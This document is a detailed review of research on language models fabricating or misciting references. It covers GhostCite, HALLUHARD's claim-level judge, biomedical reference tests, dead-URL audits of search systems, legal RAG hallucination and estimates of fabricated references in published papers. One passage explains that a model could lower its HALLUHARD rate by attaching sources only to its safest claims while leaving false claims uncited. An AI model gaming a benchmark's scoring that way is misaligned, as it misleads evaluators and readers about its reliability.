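The *GhostCite* program compares only titles. A reference passes if its title is more than 90% similar to one found in DBLP, Google Scholar or a general web search. The researchers checked 400 passes and 400 failures by hand, and found that the program had classified all the passes and 392 of the failures correctly. But a reference with the wrong authors or year can still pass, and generic titles pass easily. In the field of digital libraries, the most common valid title was "Digital Libraries".

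The number of references requested made no consistent difference to the rate of invalid references. When the researchers switched on web search and step-by-step reasoning together, the average rate rose slightly, from 52.7% to 54.8%. The rate changed by less than four percentage points for ten of the 13 models. It fell by 7.7 points for Baidu's ERNIE, but rose by 16.4 points for GPT-5 and 18.7 points for ByteDance's Seed model.

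The researchers suggest that hallucination is a basic limit of what the models know about the literature, whatever the prompt. Their study is weak evidence about search because it changed two settings at once, through a third-party service that may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. When Fan and colleagues switched on search for *HALLUHARD*, reference failures on research questions fell by more than three quarters for both GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

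*Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (Topaz, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models without web search by removing one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asking the models to supply it. The researchers searched four databases for each title the models gave and checked whether the accompanying DOI or PubMed number led to the same paper. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% were fabricated. The rate was 35.3% for the five models released in 2026.

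Some of these models declined to answer, and the ranking depends on whether those responses are counted. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate, 10.2% of all responses, but it declined 52.1% of the time. When it did give a reference, the reference was fabricated 21.3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave fabricated references in 13.0% of all responses and rarely declined, so the references it gave were more likely to be real. Opus 4.8 still produced fewer fabricated references per request. *GhostCite* did not let models decline, since its prompt required the full number of references and forbade apologies.

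DeepSeek V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick took part in all three audits, so their results show how much the method matters.

| Audit | Task | What counts as a failure | DeepSeek V3.1 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GhostCite* | List exactly 10, 20 or 30 computer-science papers | No closely matching title | 14.2% | 45.8% |
| *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* | Mainly, list at least eight papers in one of four fields | Score below 80 for title, authors and year | 28.9% | 33.5% |
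| Topaz and colleagues | Supply one missing biomedical reference | No real paper with a matching identifier | 54.6% | 63.5% |

DeepSeek's rate is twice as high in Naser's audit as in *GhostCite*, but Maverick's is lower, so no single conversion factor would make the two audits comparable. The choice of subjects may explain part of the difference. In *GhostCite*, the average rate across models ranged from 28.8% for research on language processing to 80.2% for digital libraries. In Naser's audit, it ranged from 26.6% for language technology to 50.1% for structural engineering.

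The gap can be even wider when one study tests a model directly and another tests the consumer product. *GhostCite* found an invalid rate of 50.9% for GPT-5. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* tested the default version of ChatGPT-5 on questions from orthopaedic guidelines and found that 7.1% of its 2,736 references were fabricated. These numbers don't show that ChatGPT-5 is seven times as reliable as GPT-5.

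### Real papers with the wrong details

Many references that pass an existence check have wrong or missing details. To isolate this problem, Rao and Callison-Burch gave their three search-enabled models, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, a real paper's title and first one or two authors, and asked for its record in BibTeX, a standard format for storing references. If a paper had appeared both as a preprint and in a journal, they counted the details of either version as correct.

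Of the 1,372 records with errors, 65% had one or two bad fields. Only 14 had three or more fields taken from a different source. Details were missing in 10.1% of fields and invented in 1.8%.

| Field | Correct |
|---|---|
| First author's surname | 91.1% |
| Year | 88.3% |
| Title | 80.6% |
| Page numbers | 77.5% |
| DOI | 75.5% |
| Issue number | 72.0% |

The author score is inflated because the request already contained the first author's name. When Rao and Callison-Burch required every author's surname to be correct, accuracy fell to 79.6%. Page numbers were correct for 93.2% of highly cited papers but only 41.4% of recent ones.

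An existence score would miss many of these errors. The formula used by Zhao, Tang and Qian gives no weight to page numbers, issue numbers or the DOI itself. It also allows some invented authors. A reference to a two-author paper still scores above 0.85 and passes if only the second author's name is wrong.

Invented co-authors are common. Among the references that Topaz and colleagues matched to a real paper with a working identifier, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% of those that named individual authors had a correct author list. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the others were made up. References from Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched real papers at almost the same rate, 77.6% and 76.6%. Opus named the authors correctly in 78.7% of these references, compared with 28.7% for Sonnet, a difference that the existence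 rate alone would not show.

These errors are easier to fix than fabrication because a correct record often exists. Rao and Callison-Burch wrote software that fetches the official record, then asked each model to revise its own entry against it. The share of fully correct entries rose from 50.9% to 78.3%, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8% of the fields that had been correct. In a separate test, GPT-5 and Claude searched, fetched the record and wrote the entry in one process, and introduced errors into 4.8% of the correct fields.

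### Real works that a check cannot find

No database lists every publication. Workshop papers, regional journals and very recent articles are often missing, and a program that checks citations may mistake them for fabrications. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) compared checkers on 2,526 references that were either genuine or deliberately corrupted. The share of genuine references wrongly flagged ranged from 4.3% to 70.2%, depending on the checker.

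More searching did not necessarily help. When Kim and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a lookup tool, it caught more bad references, but its false-alarm rate rose from about 13% to 43%. Models with such tools tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details contradict a known record.

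Ready-made checking tools have similar trouble. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five of them on 104 references they had checked by hand. Each tool wrongly flagged 20 to 53 of the 71 real references and missed 1 to 15 of the 33 bad ones, partly because the databases had gaps and partly because the tools often misread references when extracting them from PDF files.

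False alarms matter more when fewer references are fabricated. In a later run without the lookup tool, Sonnet 4.6 caught 91.6% of the bad references in *HALLMARK* and wrongly flagged 16.1% of the genuine ones. At those rates, if it checked 1,000 references from a closed-book model, half of them fabricated, it would flag about 458 fabricated references and 80 real ones. About 85% of its flags would be right, which may be good enough for auditing a chatbot. If only 20 of the 1,000 were fabricated, it would flag about 18 fabricated references and 158 real ones. Only about one flag in ten would be right, so a flag could be a poor basis for accusing an author.

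To account for missing database records, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) measures the rate of unmatched references in papers written before language models were common and treats it as the normal level of database gaps. It counts only the increase since then as hallucination. This method can estimate the rate of hallucinated references across a large collection of papers, but it can't identify which references are fabricated.

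Asking a model the same question again can also help identify fabricated references without a database, because real papers tend to reappear and fabricated ones usually change. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, 88.9% of the references that a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a database record, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. When three or more models gave the same reference, it matched a record 95.6% of the time. This test favours famous papers and would reject many obscure but real ones.

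Existence checks also don't test whether the cited work supports the claim. Neither Zhao, Tang and Qian nor Topaz and colleagues tested this, and *GhostCite* asked for lists of references with no claims attached. A model can do well on such tests by citing famous papers. In Naser's audit, the median verified reference had between 359 and 1,133 citations, depending on the model, while the typical paper in those fields has 50 to 100. In *GhostCite*, the models' most frequent graphics reference was the paper that introduced NeRF, a method for building 3D scenes from photographs. An answer that cited this paper after every sentence would have an existence rate of 100%, even if the paper supported none of them.

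## A benchmark that requires a citation for every factual claim

*HALLUHARD*, which Fan and colleagues released in February 2026, checks both whether cited sources exist and whether they support the claims they are cited for. The researchers ask models open-ended questions and instruct them to cite a source for their factual claims. A judge then looks for each source, reads it and decides whether it backs the claim.

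The citations make long answers easier to check because they give the judge a source for each claim. No answer key can cover everything a chatbot might write about a legal dispute or a cancer drug. Fan and colleagues also wanted a harder test than the existing ones. GPT-5 with web search already scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with an estimated error rate of 3% in the benchmark itself.

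### The questions and the citation instruction

The benchmark has 950 opening questions in four fields.

| Field | Questions | Origin | Example, shortened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | 200 from *Hallucination-Free?*, 50 modelled on California bar exams | Can a witness testify that the defendant spoke of leaving town the night before an alleged assault? |
| Research | 250 | Abstracts of papers published up to 2023 | How do survival analysis methods handle censored observations? |
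| Medicine | 250 | Clinical guidelines available before 2023 | What role do protein kinase inhibitors play in treating cancer? |
| Coding | 200 | Programming requests in Python, R, Scala and Elixir | Which five Scala libraries implement a gossip protocol? |

GPT-5-mini wrote the research and medical questions from the source documents, and experts reviewed them. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. Fan and colleagues chose older documents so that the models would likely have seen them in training.

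Each question starts a three-turn conversation. After the first and second answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question. The model under test sees the whole conversation so far, and all three questions include the citation instruction.

The instruction for legal questions is to give precise citations to any relevant cases or statutes, with *pinpoint references* to the exact page or passage. Every sentence that relies on a legal authority or another outside source must end with a citation. The answer may include a reference list, but only of works cited in the text.

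The instruction gives no guidance for a model that is unsure of a source. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, by contrast, Naser told models to cite only papers they were confident existed.

### From an answer to a verdict

For law, research and medicine, the judge is a program that uses GPT-5-mini and works in four steps:

1. **Extract.** It lists the claims in the answer that come with a source, and records the source for each.
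2. **Search.** It searches the web for evidence on each claim, collecting five results at a time. It stops when it has enough evidence or after five rounds.
3. **Read.** It opens the most promising results, usually up to two web pages and one PDF per round, and selects the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. **Rule.** It decides whether the reference is correct and whether the source supports the claim. If it cannot decide, it passes the claim to a model that can run its own searches.

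A *reference failure* means the judge cannot identify the source or the citation has a wrong detail. A *content failure* means the source does not fully support the claim. The benchmark counts a claim with either failure as a hallucination, so its "hallucination rate" includes fabricated sources, wrong citation details and claims that the cited source does not fully support.

Fan and colleagues illustrate a content failure with a claim that SimpleQA's questions cover "diverse topics and time-sensitive knowledge". The claim correctly cites the SimpleQA paper, and the part about diverse topics is true. It still fails because SimpleQA requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

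A legal citation passes only if every detail in it matches a real record, including the parties, volume, page, court and year. The judge may not overlook even an obvious typing error. The claim also fails if the pinpoint is wrong, even if a lawyer could easily find the case from its name. The instruction to include pinpoints therefore gives the model an extra detail to get wrong.

### Agreement with human readers

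To test the judge, two postgraduate students extracted and checked the claims in ten answers to research questions. They took about ten hours to assess roughly 120 claims. Fan and colleagues compared the students' agreed verdicts with those of their own judge and two alternatives: an OpenAI model with web search, and SAFE, a 2024 fact-checking program that reads only the snippets shown in search results.

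| Comparison | Agreement on references | Agreement on content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| *HALLUHARD* judge with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Reading full texts helped the *HALLUHARD* judge. In about half of the cases where it was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little text to decide. The *HALLUHARD* judge also cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. The judge's extraction step found all 120 claims that both students had found, plus eight more, seven of which the researchers considered valid.

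For law, one person reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of those on references and 86% of those on content. The reviewer was asked whether the judge was right, which may have raised agreement compared with an independent assessment.

Many disagreements were about strictness. The students accepted a reference to a physics education article, but the judge rejected it because it gave the last page as 644 instead of 645. In law, the most common problem with references was that the searches returned too little evidence. The judge rejected a reference to a real appeals court decision because it could not confirm the page numbers.

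The judge was sometimes too strict about content and sometimes too lenient. It rejected a claim about Carol Dweck's book on mindset because the answer had added sample questions for physics teachers that are not in the book. It accepted a claim about a trademark case over the name "Fish-Fri", but the human reviewer found that the answer had wrongly treated the ruling as a general rule about puns. The two students disagreed with each other in similar ways, mainly over whether a source had to use the same terms as the claim.

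The 87.9% agreement on content is less impressive than it looks because it isn't corrected for chance. Without search, the models failed on 75% to 97% of research claims. If the ten answers had similar failure rates, a judge that rejected every claim would also agree with the students most of the time. Fan and colleagues report neither a kappa nor the share of claims that the students rejected, and they describe no human check of the medical or coding verdicts. The judge is probably accurate enough to detect a 30-percentage-point difference between two systems, but a difference of two or three points could easily come from its errors.

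### Results with and without web search

Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate of the 17 configurations tested, 30.2%. Its rate without search was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode had the lowest rate without search, 53.8%, and GPT-5-nano had the highest, 85.1%. The models came out between August and December 2025, so these rates may not apply to newer ones.

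The researchers tested search with only two models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. They did not test Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links its search tool returned, and they did not test the open models with search because the interfaces for those models had no built-in search.

| Configuration | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
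| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |

Search greatly reduced failures in research and medicine for both models. It made little difference to GPT-5.2 in law or to Opus 4.5 in coding, where the rates rose by two to three points. Changes that small may be noise. When Fan and colleagues ran another model, GLM-4.7, at three settings of *temperature*, which controls how random its word choices are, its rate in law ranged from 64.6% to 69.4% with no consistent trend.

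These rates count a true claim as a failure if its citation has the wrong page number or if the cited source leaves out one detail, and the benchmark does not separate such claims from false ones. The rates therefore do not measure how often the models were wrong about the facts, although The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* described the result for Opus 4.5 with search as "incorrect information in nearly a third of all cases".

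The table below adds a calculated column to the earlier figures from Fan and colleagues for research questions.

| Configuration | Reference failures | Content failures | Content failures among claims with a correct reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 49% |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 74% |
| Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 24% |

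The last column is useful because the two kinds of failure overlap. Under the judge's rules for law, which resemble those for research, a claim with a failed reference automatically fails on content too, so the content column includes claims whose source did not exist or had wrong details. For Opus 4.5 without search, 84.0% of claims failed in some way and 38.6% had a bad reference, so 45.4% had a correct reference but failed on content. This means that 74% of the claims with correct references (61.4% of all claims) failed on content.

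Besides replacing made-up references with real ones, search made correct references more likely to fully support the claims they were cited for. Among Opus 4.5's claims with correct references, the share not fully supported by the source fell from 74% to 24%. GPT-5.2 improved less, and its sources still did not fully support about half of such claims.

This difference may partly come from the kinds of sources the models chose. Opus 4.5 cited encyclopedias much more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Many of these papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the judge could open but the models could not open from the search results. GPT-5.2 may therefore have described papers it had not read in full. An encyclopedia article is easier to open and summarize accurately, but someone asking a research question may prefer the original paper, so a lower failure rate does not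 necessarily mean the sources were more useful.

### Why later answers did worse

In law, research and medicine, failure rates tended to rise as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. They found that some incorrect references from the first answer to a research question reappeared in later answers.

| Model | Incorrect references | Repeated later |
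|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no reasoning | 166 | 34 (20.5%) |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 152 | 19 (12.5%) |
| Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 (3.9%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 (3.7%) |

This shows that errors can carry over, but repeated references are too rare to explain much of an increase for Opus 4.5 or DeepSeek. This count would not include cases where a model builds on an earlier false statement without repeating its reference.

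Another possibility is that the follow-up questions were harder. In law, the researchers told the model playing the user to ask specific questions about precedents, cases or principles. Such questions often require less familiar facts, which models are more likely to get wrong.

Coding showed the opposite trend, with fewer failures in later turns. The researchers attribute this to requests narrowing from building a whole program to fixing one function, which left less room for invention. In law or medicine, narrower questions could increase failures if the answer depends on an obscure ruling or a detail in a guideline. The study did not test the same follow-up questions in new conversations, which would help separate the effect of earlier mistakes from the difficulty of the questions.

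### How the scoring rules shape the rate

The instruction requires citations, but the judge does not penalize a model for leaving them out. The extraction step skips claims without a source, expressions of uncertainty, and references at the end of an answer that are not clearly tied to a claim. A model can therefore lower its rate by citing sources only for the claims it has the highest confidence in.

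The longer nap answer has six claims and five citations. The legal extraction rules treat each reference as a separate item, so the judge would check five items. The accident, 3 a.m. and blood-pressure citations would fail, for a failure rate of 60%. If the chatbot removed the accident and blood-pressure citations but kept the claims, the judge would check only three items and the rate would drop to 33%. The answer would still contain the false claim about blood pressure, but without a source the reader could check.

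To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions in each of law, research and medicine, and checked up to five randomly chosen claims from each answer, for at most 1,500 claims per model in each field. They argue that a fixed sample makes it easier to compare models that write different numbers of claims. It also stops the longest answers from dominating the average. But a model can still do well by making a few safe claims, and the rate does not show how many bad claims a whole answer contains. Answers with ten and forty claims each contribute five to the sample, even though models set to reason for longer tended to make more claims.

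Counting partial support as a failure also raises the rate. If a sentence makes two points and the source confirms only one, the claim fails. The judge assesses each reference separately, so the claim can fail even when a second source confirms the other point. The two citations in the earlier cycling example pass under the rules of the 2023 search-engine audit, but they could both fail here if the judge compared each page with the whole sentence.

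One rule may make the measured rate too low. If the judge cannot open a page because the site blocks access or returns a "not found" error, it can record a technical problem instead of a failure. Some fabricated web citations could therefore go uncounted, unless the judge finds through other searches that the source does not exist.

The benchmark scores coding answers differently. The judge reads the whole answer and looks for packages that don't exist, installation commands that cannot work, and invented functions or function settings. An answer fails if it contains even one of these errors. Fan and colleagues chose to judge whole answers because a function can look invented in isolation when the answer defines it elsewhere. The score covers 600 answers per model and doesn't take citations into account.

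The four-field average therefore combines three claim-level rates for citations with one response-level rate for code. Without coding, the average for Opus 4.5 with search stays at about 31%, but the average for GPT-5.2 with search rises from 38% to 46%, so the gap between them grows from 8 to 15 percentage points.

### The missing comparison

All of the benchmark's conversations include the citation instruction, so the results cannot show how the instruction affects the failure rate. It might lead a model to attach doubtful sources to claims it would otherwise have left uncited, but it might also lead the model to drop claims it has no source for or to search more carefully.

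Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment with 350 short questions whose templates did not ask for citations. Some questions were about real but obscure papers and artworks. One, for example, asked for the identifier of a paper that had been cited six times. Others used the same wording to ask about papers and artworks that do not exist. The models declined more often when the item was fictitious and gave false answers more often when it was real but obscure. The researchers suggest that the training data contains just enough about obscure items to prompt a guess.

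The models declined to answer these short questions much more often than the long ones. Leaving out the citation instruction might have contributed, and so might asking for a single fact instead of posing an open-ended question.

Rerunning the main benchmark without the instruction would not be enough to show the instruction's effect, because the judge checks only cited claims. If the models cited less, it would check fewer claims, and those might be more likely to be correct. A fair comparison would require asking the same models the same questions with and without the instruction, and checking every factual claim in both sets of answers, cited or not.

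## Audits of search-backed systems and published papers

In *HALLUHARD*, Fan and colleagues wrote the citation instruction themselves. In everyday use, the product's maker writes part of the prompt and the user writes the rest. Researchers who audit real output have to work with the text as it is. The 2023 audit of four search engines was an early example, and much larger audits appeared in 2026.

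### Web addresses that lead nowhere

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published an audit of the web addresses that search-backed systems give as sources. For the first part, they analysed existing answers from ten Google, OpenAI and Anthropic systems to DRBench, a set of 100 research tasks in Chinese and English. For the second, they asked three newer models questions from ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by experts in 32 fields, and collected 168,021 addresses. They report 53,090 addresses for the DRBench part, but the counts for the ten systems add up to 23,269. The larger figure probably covers all 23 systems in the DRBench collection.

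A program tests each address in two steps:

1. **Request the page.** If the server returns an error or doesn't answer, the address counts as *non-resolving*. The program makes an exception for "access forbidden" errors, because many publishers use them to block automated visitors.
2. **Search the Wayback Machine.** An archived copy from any date makes the address *stale* rather than *hallucinated*.

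Suppose an answer cites two pages on a hospital's website, and both return "not found". A web archive has a 2021 copy of the first page, so the hospital probably moved or deleted it. The archive has no copy of the second, so the model probably made up the address.

Gaps in the archive can make a real page count as hallucinated. An invented address can also count as stale if the archive once saved an error page there, or as working if the site sends every unknown address to its home page.

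The first step also produces errors. Rao and colleagues reopened 600 doubtful ExpertQA addresses in a real browser. Almost all the "access forbidden" pages existed, which supports making an exception for them. But 34 of the 65 addresses that had failed to connect also existed, and the main audit counts failed connections as non-resolving. The researchers describe their rates as lower bounds, but some of these errors push the rates up, so the true figures could be lower or higher.

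The table shows the DRBench results. All ten systems date from 2025 or earlier.

| System | Addresses per task | Hallucinated | Stale | All non-resolving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113.1 | 13.3% | 5.2% | 18.5% |
| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 3.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 5.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 3.2% | 5.2% | 8.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 4.8% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
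| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.4 | 3.0% | 4.8% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o | 3.9 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |

These are the figures behind the audit's headline ranges of 3–13% hallucinated and 5–18% non-resolving.

The top two systems are *deep research agents*, which run many searches in succession and write a long report. Rao and colleagues conclude that such agents cite more sources and fabricate addresses at a higher rate, 10.7% compared with 4.8% for the other eight systems. Both agents did cite more, but the higher rate comes from Google's agent, which produced about nine-tenths of the two agents' hallucinated addresses. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight ordinary search systems.

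With ordinary search, 4.8% of the URLs Gemini 2.5 Pro cited were hallucinated, or fewer than one per answer. In the deep research version, the rate was 13.3%, or about 15 per report. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may blend the URLs of pages it has read into plausible new ones, and that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has opened, but they could not inspect either system to check.

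Citing many sources does not in itself seem to cause fabrication. The four OpenAI search models gave the fewest web addresses per task but had higher hallucination rates than the other four ordinary search systems. None of their dead addresses had an archived copy, which Rao and colleagues take as a sign that the addresses did not come from search results. The evidence is limited, since GPT-4.1 had only about 18 dead addresses. Extraction errors could also produce this result, because the program finds addresses by their pattern, and one stray character at the end can turn a working link into a dead address with no archived copy.

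### Dead links by field

In the ExpertQA results, 8.2% of the URLs given by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 did not resolve. The combined rate ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude's rate varied more by field, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine.

These rates include every kind of dead link, and Rao and colleagues do not report how many were hallucinated. The addresses also came from the source lists that each vendor's search tool returned, not from the text of the answers. These lists can include pages that the model never cited, and a dead link in them is more likely to come from an outdated search index than from the model making up an address. The differences between fields may therefore mainly reflect how often each field's websites change. Rao and colleagues point out that health organisations frequently update and move their pages.

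Dead links are easy to catch before an answer reaches the reader. Rao and colleagues gave the three models a tool that runs the same kind of check, and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of addresses confirmed as dead fell below 1% for all three, although the tool could not classify another 10% to 20%. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final addresses were dead.

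### Unsupported claims in legal answers

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, compared legal answers with their source documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program retrieves passages and a model answers from them. The researchers built the eight systems themselves, so the study is closer to a laboratory test than a product audit. It does not score citations, but it is useful here because it reports the number of claims per answer alongside the error rates.

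The questions come from a benchmark that the same researchers describe in *Fine-grained Claim-level RAG Benchmark for Law* (2026). GPT-4 wrote 149 questions in English about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and 168 in French about Luxembourg's civil code. A legal expert then reviewed them. For each question, a search program retrieved ten passages from the relevant law. The researchers paired each of four models with two such programs: BM25, which matches words, and E5, which matches meaning.

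A judge then split every answer into claims. A claim counts as hallucinated if neither the reference answer nor any of the ten passages supports it, even if it is true. The table gives the GDPR results. The last column is calculated from the study's counts of unsupported claims in each answer.

| Search program and model | Claims per answer | Claim-level rate | Response-level rate | Unsupported claims per answer |
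|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25, GPT-5 | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% | 0.34 |
| BM25, GPT-4 | 13.5 | 2.9% | 30.9% | 0.42 |
| BM25, Llama 3.1 8B | 10.6 | 4.6% | 29.5% | 0.45 |
| BM25, Mixtral 8x7B | 10.1 | 3.4% | 20.1% | 0.29 |
| E5, GPT-5 | 9.5 | 5.6% | 36.2% | 0.65 |
| E5, Llama 3.1 8B | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% | 0.85 |
| E5, GPT-4 | 6.9 | 3.0% | 20.1% | 0.22 |
| E5, Mixtral 8x7B | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% | 0.26 |

GPT-5 with BM25 wrote the longest answers and had the lowest share of unsupported claims. GPT-4 with E5 had twice that share, but its answers were so much shorter that they averaged fewer unsupported claims, 0.22 per answer compared with 0.34. The two systems had the same share of answers containing an unsupported claim. On the civil code, GPT-5 with BM25 again made the most claims, 7.5 per answer, and had the lowest shares of unsupported claims (1.2%) and of answers containing one (8.3%).

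Better passages probably explain part of this result. On the GDPR questions, the passages BM25 retrieved for GPT-5 contained about 86% of the facts in the reference answers, compared with 65% for E5. With E5's passages, GPT-5's claim-level rate rose from 1.5% to 5.6%, perhaps because it filled the gaps from memory.

The scoring rule also favours long answers that stay close to the passages. Only about half of the claims GPT-5 made with BM25 matched the reference answer. Nearly all the others passed because one of the ten passages supported them, whether or not they helped answer the question.

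The most verbose system no longer had the lowest rate of unsupported claims on a second set of 142 questions, which a legal expert wrote without AI. GPT-5 made more claims than GPT-4, and a larger share of them were unsupported, with both search programs and on both laws. With BM25 on the civil code, for example, GPT-5 made 4.9 claims per answer and 11.8% were unsupported, compared with 2.7 claims and 3.1% for GPT-4. Das and colleagues say that the main trends carried over, and the GPT models did still do better than Llama.

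Small differences in these rates mean little because the judge is unreliable. When the researchers tested it on GDPR claims the expert had labelled, it missed 27% of the supported ones. It was even worse at identifying claims that contradict the law. The study's "strict" rates count only these contradictions, so they should never exceed the ordinary rates. But for GPT-5 with BM25 on the civil code, the strict response-level rate is 16.6%, twice the ordinary one.

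### Fabricated references in published papers

A fabricated reference does more lasting damage if an author copies it into a paper. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, a preprint from May 2026, estimates how often this happens. The researchers checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dated January 2020 to August 2025. The papers came from three preprint archives (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN) and from PubMed Central, a library of mostly peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

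As in *GhostCite*, the check covers only titles. A program searched for each title in the indexes Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex and found 95.1% of them. GPT-4o-mini then removed entries that were not academic works and corrected titles that the program had misread, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, the researchers searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

The databases have gaps, so the researchers count only the increase in the share of unmatched references since before ChatGPT, when that share was fairly stable. If 1,000 of every 100,000 references had no match in 2022 and 1,390 had none in 2025, they would estimate that 390 of every 100,000 references in 2025, or 0.39%, were hallucinated.

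| Archive | Estimated hallucinated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The researchers estimate that papers in the four archives gained 146,932 hallucinated references in 2025. The figure is less precise than it looks because they assumed that the trend up to August continued until December. They also checked only a tenth of the recent papers in PubMed Central, which accounts for almost two-thirds of the August total.

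The method depends on the baseline staying the same. If authors now cite more works that the databases don't cover, some of the increase comes from real sources. But the increase was larger in fields where abstracts show more signs of AI-assisted writing, as one would expect if chatbots were responsible. The estimate could also be too low, because it misses fabricated references that reuse a real title.

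Topaz and four co-authors audited individual references in PubMed Central papers from January 2023 to February 2026 for a letter in *The Lancet*. They flagged 4,046 of 97.1 million references as fabricated, according to The Decoder. That is about half of the 8,140 that the baseline method estimates for August 2025 alone. The *Lancet* audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology points out, and did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed, so its count is best read as a minimum.

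Both audits found a steep rise. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

Errors in reading the references can cause far more false alarms. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (İlter, 2026) corrects an earlier version of the same study, which had reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models could not be traced. The earlier version read the references from PDF files. It often joined a DOI to the words after it, which broke the DOI, and it mistook pieces of tables for references. None of the 939 citations it flagged was fabricated. When İlter read the papers' source files instead, 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) were fabricated.

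The audit of 111 million references also had to read PDF files for about 39% of arXiv papers. Subtracting the baseline removes errors from reading PDFs if they are as common now as they were before 2023. Florath (2026), in *Measuring Citations to Predatory Journals at Scale*, found that some authors include their whole reference database in their source files, so an audit that reads those files may count works the paper never cites.

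### From a chatbot's answer to a printed reference

The 0.39% rate in arXiv papers depends on how often authors take references from a language model, how often the model fabricates them, and how often authors and reviewers fail to notice. It is not the rate at which models fabricate references, because most references in those papers may never have come from a chatbot, and authors presumably delete some of the fabricated ones before they submit.

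Suppose authors take 5% of their references from a chatbot, 20% of those are fabricated, and 40% of the fabricated ones reach publication. Fabricated references then make up about 0.4% of the total. The share is also about 0.4% if authors take 20% of their references from a chatbot that fabricates only 4%, one-fifth as often, and half of the fabricated ones reach publication. Because the share depends on chatbot use and on checking as well as on the fabrication rate, its rise since 2023 does not show that models have become worse. Growing use could cause the rise even if each new model fabricated less often than the last.

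The audit's researchers estimate that 78.8% of non-existent references in arXiv submissions get past the moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. They also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published journal versions, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained. Nobody knows how many other hallucinated references authors caught before submitting their papers.

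Most of the increase came from papers in which at most a tenth of the references had no match. Papers in which at least half were unmatched remained rare, except on SSRN, where their share rose by two percentage points. This pattern fits the researchers' suggestion that authors accept a chatbot's mixture of real and fabricated references without checking each one. Fabricated references were more concentrated in İlter's sample, where two papers contained 11 of the 13.

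### The missing prompts

Audits of published papers can show how many fabricated references survive peer review, which laboratory tests of chatbots cannot. Similarly, auditing the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed how many dead links it produces, which a test of the model with ordinary search would have missed. But the deep research version runs more searches and writes longer reports, and Google may also give it different instructions about sources, so the audit cannot separate the effects of these differences on dead links.

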